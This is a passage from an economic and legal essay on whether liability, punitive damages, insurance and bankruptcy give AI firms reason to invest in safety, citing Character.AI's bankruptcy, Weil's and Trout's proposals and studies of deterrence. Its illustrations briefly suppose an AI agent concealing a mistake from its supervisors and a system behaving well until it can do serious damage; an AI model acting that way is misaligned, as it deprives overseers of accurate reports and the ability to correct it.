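General Motors may have drawn this lesson. One of its internal memos told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous", "safety" and "deathtrap" in reports. A 315-page report on the ignition switch investigation mentioned no study weighing the cost of a repair against the lives it would save. Viscusi found that even a crude study would have favoured a recall, which GM priced at $100 million in 2007. Preventing the thirteen deaths that GM later acknowledged would have been worth $118 million at the official value of a life. Viscusi thinks GM's earlier experience in court probably contributed to this culture, but admits that nobody has shown this.

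The experiments don't establish that jurors object to analysis itself. The company that did no analysis "did not believe" that the risk was significant, while those that did one expected ten deaths and went ahead anyway. Jurors may have punished the companies for what they knew, and the law usually treats a conscious disregard for safety as worse than a mistake. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts Viscusi's results but says they may reflect a clash between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice, rather than an error in jurors' thinking. MacCoun adds that such experiments can reveal a tendency but don't measure how strong it would be in a real trial, where jurors hear both sides and deliberate.

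Another explanation is that juries punish companies for setting too low a value on lives. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against GM, later reduced to about $1 billion, after six people were burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. In 1973 a GM engineer had valued each life at $200,000 and calculated that preventing fuel fires was worth $2.20 per car. Moving the tank would have cost $8.59 per car. Using a more realistic value of $7 million per life, Viscusi puts the benefit at $77 per car, so the jurors were right that GM should have moved the tank. But undervaluation can't explain the result of the experiment, where the award rose when the company valued lives more highly.

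In other cases, jurors may have reacted to concealment. A jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a rear door opened in a crash and a six-year-old boy was thrown out. The family's lawyers stressed that a better latch cost 50 cents per vehicle, but also accused executives of deciding that hiding the defect would be cheaper than admitting it. An appeals court later overturned the award.

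Viscusi's critics also point to the funding of some of this work. Multinational Monitor (1999), an advocacy magazine, reported that Exxon funded an earlier Viscusi article against punitive damages while the company was contesting a $5 billion award over an oil spill in Alaska. That is a reason to look for independent replications, but the design and figures of the juror experiments are public, so readers can judge them on their merits.

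Viscusi would protect companies that use the government's methods to weigh the costs and benefits of safety fixes. A plaintiff could not use a company's analysis against it if the analysis showed that a fix cost more than it was worth, but could if the company had rejected a fix that was worth the cost. This would reward honest calculation, provided that courts checked the company's estimate of how many injuries the fix would prevent. AI companies would have particular trouble making that estimate, because they seldom know before release how often their products will cause harm.

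Fear of juries has not yet stopped AI companies from measuring errors. OpenAI published some of its results while the Raine family was suing it, though those results showed improvement. It would be much more dangerous for a company to keep an internal study recommending a fix that it then rejected. No chatbot maker appears to have lost an injury case yet, so these companies can't tell which kind of record would hurt them most.

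### When punitive damages deter too much

The multiplier is meant for firms that often escape liability. If every victim is already fully compensated, any punitive award makes the firm pay for more harm than it caused. Suppose a product is worth $800 million a year to its maker and users together, after costs, and causes $500 million a year of harm to other people, so society is better off with it. If courts double every payment, the firm will owe $1 billion a year and should withdraw the product, even if it could charge users the product's full value to them. The three states supporting Tesla make a version of this argument. According to Electrek, they say in their brief that excessive punitive damages deter innovation that benefits society.

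Large awards also attract more claims, which lowers the multiplier that courts should use. If awards of $50 million raised the claim rate from 10% to 30%, the firm would pay an average of $15 million for each $5 million injury. At that claim rate, an award of about $16.7 million would be enough to make the firm pay an average of $5 million per injury.

Juries don't seem to adjust for any of this. In *Punitive Damages*, Hersch and Viscusi found 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million. Juries made 95% of them, and those juries' awards had no significant correlation with compensatory damages. An unpredictable penalty can still give a firm a reason to take more care if that care makes the penalty less likely. But if the amount depends mainly on the lawyer, the jury and the wording of an old memo, the firm may do better to spend its money on lawyers and on controlling what employees write.

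Explaining the formula to jurors has not worked well either. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, 353 people eligible for jury service applied it to a series of cases, and few got the right answer. Many abandoned it after a plaintiff's lawyer suggested a figure or after they read about similar awards in the news.

Judges could set the amount instead, since they can at least apply a formula consistently. But MacCoun cites studies in which professional judges also overestimated how foreseeable an accident had been, and Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes the evidence that juries are unusually bad at this. A judge would also need to know the claim rate, which nobody has measured for AI products.

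## Who bears the cost when insurers, customers or creditors are involved?

The chatbot firm in the earlier example pays $20 million a year in claims itself. Many firms arrange for someone else to pay, such as an insurer or a business that uses the chatbot. If the firm goes bankrupt, its victims and other creditors absorb whatever it can't pay. In these cases, the firm will spend money on a fix only if it receives some of the savings.

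### How insurance changes the firm's calculation

Suppose an insurer takes over all the firm's claims and adds 20% for its own costs and profit, so the premium is $24 million a year. If the insurer halves the premium when the firm halves its harm rate, the firm saves $12 million, compared with $10 million without insurance. If the insurer charges $24 million whatever the firm does, the firm saves nothing and has less reason to prevent harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. Even a $1 million fix that halved the injuries would then lose the firm money, apart from any savings on losses that insurance doesn't cover, such as lost customers.

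Most policies fall between these extremes. The firm might have to pay the first $500,000 of each claim. If its premium is flat, preventing five paid claims would save it $2.5 million. The insurer can also raise the premium after a bad year, but this works slowly when injuries are rare, because a few years without a claim are weak evidence of how safe the product is. The insurer has to examine the product itself to set a better price.

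Even a premium that tracks risk perfectly only preserves the firm's existing incentive to prevent harm. The insurer, like the firm, pays only one victim in ten because few victims claim, so the $50 million fix remains too expensive even though it would save society $250 million. Several states, including California and New York, forbid insurance for punitive damages, so the firm has to pay those itself and keeps that part of the incentive.

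An insurer has one advantage over a single firm because it sees claims against many firms. If ten businesses use the same model and each receives one odd complaint, they may all miss the pattern, but an insurer that covers all ten could notice it.

### What insurers will cover

Ordinary business policies used to have no terms on AI, so insurers could end up covering AI risks they hadn't charged for. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. A narrower one excludes only harms such as defamation. Each insurer decides whether to use the clauses, so two businesses with the same chatbot may have very different cover.

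The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Berkley's wording would have excluded claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, which could apply even to a business whose staff only used a chatbot to write emails. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

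Other insurers sell coverage for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In April 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. For example, it could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The business would presumably still bear the cost of the usual 5% of errors, so it would keep an incentive to reduce them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched that July, sells insurance for AI agents together with a safety standard and audits, which give it some basis for charging less to insure safer agents.

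The largest AI companies need far more cover than these policies offer. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. One verdict the size of Tesla's in Florida would use up most of $300 million. OpenAI had also discussed setting aside investors' money to pay claims, which would leave the company with the full incentive to prevent harm.

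### Why one fault frightens insurers

Insurers can cover large claims if the claims are independent. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of about $400 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each of which pays a $1,000 premium and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $500,000 claim. The insurer collects $10 million and expects ten claims, which cost $5 million. If the claims are independent, it will lose money only about one year in 600. Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and once in a thousand years a bad update causes a claim against every one of them. The average cost is still $5 million a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes $5 billion and can't pay.

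To avoid this, the insurer can cap what it pays for any one event or buy reinsurance, though reinsurers face the same problem. Either way, much of the largest loss goes back to the insured businesses. This restores their incentive to prevent it if they can afford to pay, but a small firm that goes bankrupt will leave its victims with most of the loss.

### Contracts between the maker and the user

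A clinic's chatbot may run on one company's model inside another company's software, and the contracts among the three determine who finally pays for any harm. A model maker's terms typically cap what it owes a business customer, often at about a year's fees, and may require the customer to cover claims arising from the customer's use of the model. If a clinic pays $200,000 a year for a model whose advice leads to a $5 million judgment against the clinic, a cap of one year's fees would leave the clinic to pay $4.8 million.

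Makers sometimes accept liability to win customers. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that a promise like this can encourage people to use the product and commit Microsoft to preventing infringement, because Microsoft will pay for any that occurs.

The victim hasn't signed these contracts, so can sue whichever firms the law makes liable. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt for its chatbot's mistake, and any contract with a supplier would only have determined whether the airline could recover the money. If the clinic can't pay, its patient may sue the model maker. The maker could then demand repayment under its contract, but would recover little from a bankrupt clinic.

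### Should the developer or the operator be liable?

De Chiara and colleagues analyse an expert, such as a surgeon or an architect, who uses an AI system to decide whether to do something risky. The system's recommendation is sometimes exact and sometimes a hallucination, which the paper treats as a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the recommendation, but the check may miss a hallucination. The developer can pay to make hallucinations rarer, but the expert can't see how much the developer has spent.

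Suppose an operation is worth $10,000 to the surgeon but does $40,000 of harm to an unsuitable patient, and half of all patients are unsuitable. When the AI recommends operating, there is an 80% chance that its recommendation is accurate and a 20% chance that it is hallucinating. If it is hallucinating, the expected harm is $20,000, which is $10,000 more than the operation is worth to the surgeon, so he shouldn't operate. A check that always detects hallucinations would therefore be worth 20% of $10,000, or $2,000. If the check costs $500, a surgeon who is liable for the harm will make it. If the developer pays for the harm instead, the surgeon will operate without checking unless he is worried enough about his reputation.

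Making the operator liable produces the right amount of checking, but the developer then pays nothing for harm and so has no reason to improve the system. De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability is better only when it makes operators check and this checking is essential.

The best rule can change as the technology improves. If the recommendation in the example were exact 98% of the time, the $500 check would be worth only $200, so nobody should pay for it. Making the developer liable would then sacrifice nothing and would encourage further improvement. But a better model can also do harm if operators stop checking while checks are still worthwhile. Conversely, better human checking can lead the developer to spend too little on accuracy.

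Shifting liability to the developer doesn't always make experts reckless. A surgeon who knows he won't bother to check the AI's output may avoid using it to protect his reputation, even though the developer would pay for any harm. Another option in the paper is to make the developer liable only if the operator has checked the output. This gives both sides a reason to be careful, and operator liability is then useful mainly where operators care little about their reputations. However, courts would need evidence of what the operator did.

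These results depend on an operator who understands the risk and can reduce it. A radiologist may fit that description, but a teenager talking to a companion chatbot hardly does. The model supports operator liability only where it leads to useful checking, so it gives little reason to leave ordinary consumers with the loss.

### Passing liability on in the price

Even when the law makes one firm pay, that firm can raise its prices. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a market in which one model provider serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can then pay for more safety training themselves. In the paper's main model, only the agencies pay for accidents.

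Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. But the provider may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of a safer model.

A provider may refuse to pay for a fix that saves more than it costs if it has to share the savings with its customer. Suppose a model costs nothing to run and is worth $30 million to an agency, before accidents that cost the agency $10 million. If the two sides split the remaining $20 million equally, the agency pays a fee of $10 million. Preventing the accidents would increase the total gain by $10 million but raise the fee by only $5 million, so the provider would refuse to spend $7 million on the fix.

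Making the provider liable needn't change this. The fee would rise to $20 million to cover the accidents, each side would again end up with $10 million, and the provider would still gain only $5 million from the fix. Tsoy likewise finds that a version with a liable provider behaves much like the original.

Liability has more effect when fees can't adjust so easily. If the provider had to charge every customer a price fixed in advance, it would keep the whole $10 million saving, so it would buy the fix. But the agencies would no longer pay for accidents, so they might stop their own safety training, which Tsoy assumes is more effective because it uses data from their business. Total spending on safety could therefore rise or fall.

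Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. In the main model, there is a single provider, accidents increase in proportion to use, and safety training never makes the product less useful. Where safeguards also block harmless requests, both the provider and the agencies would have less reason to pay for them.

### Firms that can't pay for the harm

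Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* analyzes firms that may cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm can lose only $1 billion, so its expected loss is $1 million a year. It therefore acts as if the harm were a hundredth of its true size.

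A $5 million precaution that halved the risk would save society $50 million a year but the firm only $500,000, so the firm would refuse it. A precaution that reduced the harm from $100 billion to $10 billion without changing its probability would be worth nothing to the firm, because either amount would bankrupt it.

A negligence rule gives the firm slightly more reason to take precautions than strict liability does. Suppose the firm's expected loss is $1 million, and a precaution costs $800,000 and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the firm only $500,000, so the firm doesn't buy it. Under negligence, the precaution would also protect the firm from liability if a disaster happened anyway, so it saves the full $1 million and the firm buys it. But the firm still won't buy the $5 million precaution, even if a reasonable firm clearly should, because it costs more than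 the expected loss it would remove.

If a firm can pay at most $1 billion, tripling a court award from $100 billion to $300 billion doesn't increase what it pays. Firms that can't pay for disasters may also enter businesses that would be unprofitable if they had to pay for them, which would make the industry larger.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle with five families. It reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to Duffy, and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

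Character.AI said that possible legal liabilities and its dealings with regulators had contributed to its failure, but its ordinary costs were enough to explain it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's declaration, obtained by the news site 404 Media. Computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, its reported assets would have lasted about six to twelve months.

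A company in that position has little reason to worry about a lawsuit that will take three years. But Character.AI had already closed its open-ended chats to minors, which isn't quite what the theory predicts. Regulators were a more immediate threat, and the company needed to stay attractive to a buyer.

Character.AI had difficulty finding a buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, reports that the company's banker blamed its lawsuits and regulatory problems. Bankruptcy can remove much of that obstacle. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the judge agrees, the buyer will generally get the business without the old injury claims, and people with those claims will have to seek payment from the sale money and whatever else the company has left.

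The December auction produced two winning bids. An investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs offered $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and other consideration that brought its bid to over $32 million. Disney offered $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

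As of 5 December, nobody knew what an injured user would receive. Bot Mutiny noted in October that the filings it had reviewed didn't address how the lawsuits would be treated. In general, a bankruptcy pauses lawsuits against the company, and injury claims rank behind secured debts and the cost of the bankruptcy itself. People with injury claims share what remains with other ordinary creditors.

Suppose $35 million remains at that point, and the firm owes $50 million to suppliers and other ordinary creditors and $150 million to injured users with valid claims. Everyone would receive 17.5 cents for each dollar owed. The injured users would lose about $124 million. The other creditors would lose about $41 million, instead of the $15 million they would have lost if nobody had been injured. Ordinary creditors therefore bear part of the cost of an unsafe product and have some reason to ask about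 safety before they lend, while a bank with a first claim on the assets has much less reason to ask.

Some injured people may not get even that. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, reports that Character.ai planned to inform users through blog posts and in-app links instead of by mail. Someone who stopped using the app after being harmed could easily miss the notice and the deadline for making a claim.

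The five families who settled earlier may have done better. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that Garcia's case stayed formally open until the court dismissed it in October, the month of the bankruptcy. The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much Character.AI had paid by then. A family still waiting for its money would have become another creditor. But Google was also a defendant in these cases, and a family that could collect from Google wouldn't have to depend on Character.AI.

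Character.AI once had access to far more money. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the 2024 deal in which Google paid $2.7 billion and hired the founders. Much of that money reportedly went to shareholders. No evidence suggests that anyone arranged the deal to avoid lawsuits, but it shows that a firm's value when someone is injured can be a poor guide to what it will have by the time the victim wins a case.

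The state attorneys general have mostly been concerned with users' data. They asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data from the sale, along with models trained on it. The company says no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to Smirks and Pangs. Excluding the models too would protect users' privacy but leave less money for creditors, including anyone the chatbots had injured.

### Why paying for small harms doesn't work for catastrophes

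A firm that settles a hundred injuries a year learns how often its product injures people and what the injuries cost, and it can change course if the bill grows. It can't learn the rate of catastrophes from experience, because the first one may destroy the firm. The victims of a catastrophe can't collect the money either, and after the worst disasters that some researchers fear from AI, there might be no court to sue in.

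A record of small settlements can also be misleading. Suppose a fix would prevent $10 million a year in ordinary payouts and remove a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. A firm worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so the fix is worth about $11 million a year to it. Preventing the disaster alone is worth $100 million a year to society. If the fix costs $30 million a year, the firm will conclude from its modest legal bills that paying settlements is cheaper.

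In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making firms pay for such risks before a disaster happens. Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases when the conduct that hurt the victim also created a risk too large to insure. Damages multipliers ordinarily make a firm pay for injuries to people who never sued, while Weil's version would make it pay for a disaster that might have happened but didn't.

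Suppose an AI agent conceals a mistake from its supervisors and costs a customer $2 million. A court finds that releasing an agent with this tendency created a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $100 million. If ten such cases are likely to reach court, the firm should pay $10 million in punitive damages in each. It would then expect to pay $120 million in total instead of $20 million. The firm could pay that amount, though it could not pay $1 trillion after a catastrophe. It would also be willing to spend $30 million to remove the tendency and avoid the damages.

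Weil would make punitive damages largest where preventing a small accident would do the most to prevent a large one. Otherwise the firm might stop its agent from making large payments without fixing the agent's tendency to conceal mistakes. Weil also supports strict liability for especially dangerous AI and compulsory insurance, so that firms can't avoid paying damages by having no money.

The weakest part of the proposal is its reliance on an estimated probability of catastrophe. If one expert puts the chance at one in ten thousand and another at one in a million, the right award in each case is $10 million by the first estimate and $100,000 by the second, and no past cases can show who is right. An award based on the higher estimate could drive a useful product off the market if the lower one is correct. But setting the probability at zero is also an estimate, and probably a worse one for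 some systems.

American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, while Weil would allow them against a firm that had merely created the risk. The usual limit on punitive damages, about nine times compensation, could be another obstacle. The ratio is five in the example, but it would have to be fifty if only one case were likely to reach court.

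The proposal works only if small accidents resembling the large one happen first and their victims sue. A catastrophe could come without such warnings, for example if a system behaved well until it had the opportunity to do serious damage. A firm could also settle the small cases secretly before any court considered the wider risk, although the threat of punitive damages would at least make those settlements more expensive.

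### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Insurers had almost no accident data and wouldn't cover a major disaster, so companies didn't want to build reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability and required operators to carry insurance. Today each American nuclear site must have about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further help if that isn't enough.

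After a serious accident, nuclear operators give up most of their legal defences, so the rule works much like strict liability. Claims go to the operator's insurance even if a supplier was at fault, so victims don't have to work out who made the faulty part. Insurers and the other operators have a reason to watch each plant because they would share the cost of claims. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the limits.

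Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes similar rules for the developers of the most advanced AI models, with limited strict liability and compulsory insurance. The effect on the billion-dollar firm would depend mainly on the premium. Suppose the law capped its liability at $20 billion and made it insure the full amount, at a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout:

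| Arrangement | Loss that affects the firm's decision | Saving to the firm from halving the risk | Does it buy the $5 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $1 billion | $500,000 | No |
| $20 billion of insurance, premium follows risk | $20 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| $20 billion of insurance, flat premium | None | Nothing | No |
| Firm able to pay the full harm | $100 billion | $50 million | Yes |

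If the premium depends on the firm's risk, the firm is willing to pay twenty times as much for safety as before, even though the cap leaves out four-fifths of the harm. It would still refuse a $15 million precaution that society would want. If the premium is flat, compulsory insurance removes even the small incentive the firm had before. The proposal therefore depends on whether insurers can tell a safer AI system from a more dangerous one.

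Insurers would find the risks of AI harder to assess than those of nuclear reactors. An engineer can inspect a reactor and estimate how its pumps and valves might fail, and the damage from an accident depends mostly on where the plant is. An AI model can run in many places at once, and a user may be able to copy it and remove its safeguards. But nuclear insurers also began with little data, and they learned partly by inspecting plants. An AI insurer could similarly require tests and reports of near misses, as long as the developer agreed to share them.

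Critics also object, correctly, that the cap is a subsidy, because the public bears any harm above it. But removing the cap doesn't remove the subsidy when the firm can't pay. Japan set no limit on nuclear operators' liability but required only ¥120 billion of insurance or similar security per site. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster passed ¥10 trillion, and the government had to keep the operator, TEPCO, in business so that it could pay. A large company that expects such a rescue has even less reason to prevent a disaster than one that expects to go bankrupt.

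## Does the threat of having to pay make products safer?

The break-even calculation assumes that a firm takes more care when injuries cost it more. This is hard to test because new liability rules tend to arrive alongside new technology and new regulations, and few statistics separate injuries caused by products from other accidents. The better studies use a legal change that affected some injurers but not other, similar ones.

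### Hospitals after caps on damages

Between 2003 and 2005, several American states capped medical malpractice damages for non-economic losses such as pain. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, compared hospitals in five of these states with hospitals in states that made no such change. They measured safety with the federal Patient Safety Indicators, which count mishaps that good care can usually prevent, such as infections and objects left inside patients after surgery. Mishaps generally became more frequent in the five states relative to the others. According to Relias Media, a publisher for hospital managers, injuries rose after the caps but deaths did not.

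The caps removed only part of each payout. If half of a $1 million award is for pain and the cap on that half is $250,000, the award falls to $750,000. But retired people and children have little lost income to claim, so a cap can make their cases too small for a lawyer to take, which also lowers the claim rate. Care still changed in response to the caps, even though fewer than 2% of patients with negligent injuries had filed a claim in the Harvard study of New York hospitals.

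The main weakness is that the indicators come from hospitals' own records, so a change in what hospitals recorded could look like a change in safety. States also tend to adopt caps when malpractice insurance becomes expensive, and the expense itself might affect care. The sample is also small, at five states.

*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) found that caps on malpractice damages had little effect on the quality of care. Doctors seemed to respond more when a state changed the standard by which courts judged them. Courts have traditionally compared a doctor with other doctors, often local ones, so a doctor who already follows local custom gains little legal protection from doing better, however large the damages. Similarly, if courts asked only whether a chatbot was as safe as its rivals, larger awards might change little, because a company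 that kept up with the others would owe nothing.

The two studies measured quality differently, so each could be right on its own measure. Jotwell, where law professors review one another's work, calls the evidence on whether tort law deters "maddeningly inconclusive".

### Deaths at work

Workers' compensation pays injured workers or their families without proof that the employer was careless. In exchange, workers usually can't sue their employer. Larger employers generally pay higher premiums if their workers claim more often, so they save money by preventing injuries.

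Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of workers with federal data on deaths at work to examine how death rates varied with workers' compensation benefits. They estimated that the rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation.

That estimate depends on extrapolation, because it describes a world with no benefits, while the data come from a country where some scheme covered nearly every worker. States with generous benefits may also differ from others in ways that affect safety. Still, the formula for expected liability would predict a large effect. A death at work is hard to miss and the family doesn't have to prove fault, so the claim rate should be far higher than for medical injuries.

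### Small aircraft

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for a small aircraft once it was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that age limit to measure the effect of liability. Two planes aged 17 and 19 may be nearly identical, but crash victims can sue the manufacturer only over the younger one.

*Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's summary on Marginal Revolution, reports that the end of manufacturers' liability for older planes was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident. The manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so the result shows only how owners behaved and isn't evidence that liability makes products more dangerous. An owner whose family could no longer sue the manufacturer had more reason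 to be careful. Much of the improvement came from owners flying less, and the trips they gave up were a loss to them. The study can't show whether the prospect of 18 years of liability leads manufacturers to design better planes.

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, describe a different way liability can cause accidents. Aircraft manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews conclude that this cut sales of new planes by 90%, so people kept flying old ones, and that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built planes, which crash more often. The weak point is the claim that liability caused the whole fall in sales, because fuel prices, interest rates and recessions also affected sales in those years. If liability caused only half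 of the fall, it caused much less of the increase in accidents than they estimate.

Accident rates for small planes are also a poor test of whether liability leads to safer designs. Manufacturers sold only 1,143 small planes in 1988, when the American fleet numbered around 200,000. At that rate, a safer design would have reached about half a percent of the fleet each year, so even a large improvement would hardly have changed the overall accident rate for a decade.

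### Products that never reach the market

Liability can also affect safety by discouraging new products. After the jaw-implant lawsuits that cost DuPont over $40 million, other suppliers of implant materials had reason to fear similar lawsuits. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared innovation in implants with innovation in other medical devices before and after the suppliers' risk increased. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while patenting of the polymers did not change significantly. The suppliers could sell their polymers to other industries, but the implant makers had trouble finding replacements.

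Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits against leading makers of medical devices. Firms introduced fewer new products after being sued, and so did rivals that sold the same type of device. The decline didn't spread to other types of device, and the firms kept patenting at the same rate. They apparently continued to invent but brought fewer inventions to market. However, lawsuits often follow the discovery of a hazard, and that discovery might have discouraged new products even if nobody had sued.

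Neither study measured patients' health, so neither shows whether the missing implants would have helped people or poisoned them. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that courts may be biased against novel risks, because a new product can be safer overall while harming people in an unfamiliar way. In a robotaxi case, for example, a jury sees the pedestrian the car dragged but not the people a human driver would have hit.

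### The uneasy case for product liability

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that, for many widely sold products, lawsuits by injured customers are probably not worth their cost, even if courts make no mistakes. Manufacturers of these products already lose sales when they injure customers and usually have to meet safety regulations, so liability should be credited only with the safety it adds beyond that.

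George Priest and John Graham found little sign that liability makes products much safer. American product liability expanded greatly in the 1970s and 1980s, but Priest found no matching change in accident rates. The fatal accident rate of small aircraft fell more slowly after manufacturers' liability rose than before. Graham found no measurable effect of liability on deaths in motor vehicles between 1950 and 1988. In his five case studies of car safety, including the Pinto's fuel tank, liability was never necessary for an improvement, although it sometimes hastened one.

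Lawsuits against manufacturers of the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, but the vaccine didn't become any safer. Its price rose about twentyfold, and over a million fewer preschool children received it. Legal costs came to about five dollars for every dollar of compensation. For tort cases in general, Polinsky and Shavell estimate roughly one dollar of legal and administrative costs for each dollar that victims receive.

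Liability can still help buyers by making dangerous products more expensive. Suppose a product causes an average of $3 of harm per unit, and claims over that harm cost each side $1 per unit in legal fees. Buyers who know the risk will count the $3 against the product even if they can't sue. With liability, the manufacturer adds $4 to the price and these buyers expect to spend another $1 on legal fees, so they count $5 against the product, $2 more than the harm. Buyers who are unaware of the risk undercount the harm by $3 without liability. With liability, they see only the $4 price increase and overcount it by $1. In this model, liability improves purchases only if buyers underestimate the risk by more than half.

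Many chatbot users may underestimate their risk by that much. But a free chatbot has no price for liability to raise, so its users can't learn of the risk from a higher price.

Polinsky and Shavell think liability is easier to justify for low-selling products, which reporters and regulators may never notice, and for injuries to people who were never the firm's customers.

### The reply

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, object that these studies measured the effect of adding strict liability to existing negligence law, not the effect of preventing injured customers from suing at all. Suppose negligence law prevents thirty injuries out of a hundred and strict liability prevents one more. A study of the move to strict liability would find almost no effect, but abolishing both rules would bring back all thirty-one injuries.

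Goldberg and Zipursky consider planes and vaccines unusual products. A badly designed plane may not fly, so its manufacturer would have to work hard on safety even without lawsuits. A vaccine maker has few alternative designs. Toasters and power tools leave more room for improvement. In interviews from 1983 that they cite, executives of large firms said that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, although it often didn't make clear what to change.

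They also argue that lawsuits, publicity and regulation depend on one another. Reporters learn about many hazards from court documents, and regulators respond to the news. If customers couldn't sue, the buyers and regulators that Polinsky and Shavell rely on would know less. This seems particularly important for chatbots, because much of what the public knows about the most harmful conversations with Character.AI and ChatGPT comes from families' lawsuits.

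Goldberg and Zipursky would keep product liability even if it deterred nothing, because they think someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker accountable. A cost-benefit analysis can't refute that principle, but it can show how much it costs to act on it.

In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell deny that they want to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They point out that their critics cite no study in which product liability reduced accident rates. That was a fair criticism in 2010, but a lack of good studies is weak evidence that liability has no effect. If defective products cause 5% of accidents and liability prevents a fifth of those, total accidents fall by 1%, which would be easy to miss in Priest's data. The hospital study has since found an effect of liability, but on medical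 care rather than products.

### Does reputation do the work instead?

Polinsky and Shavell's evidence on reputation consists mostly of falls in sales:

| Product | What customers heard | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol painkillers, 1982 | Seven people died after taking contaminated capsules | Market share fell from 35% to 5% |
| Odwalla juice, 1996 | Contaminated juice killed one person and made sixty ill | Sales fell by 90% |
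| Audi cars, mid-1980s | Cars accelerated suddenly | Sales fell by 69% |
| Firestone tyres | The company recalled tyres | Worldwide sales immediately fell by 50% |

These losses are larger than most legal bills, but they had little to do with how careful the firms had been. A criminal had tampered with the Tylenol, and a federal study later attributed the sudden acceleration of Audis to their drivers. Tylenol regained a 24% market share within months, after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons. Firestone's customers reacted only after the tyres had probably killed many people over several years. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that customers respond weakly to injuries that are small, rare, hard to trace, delayed or concealed. Many injuries from chatbots have several of these features.

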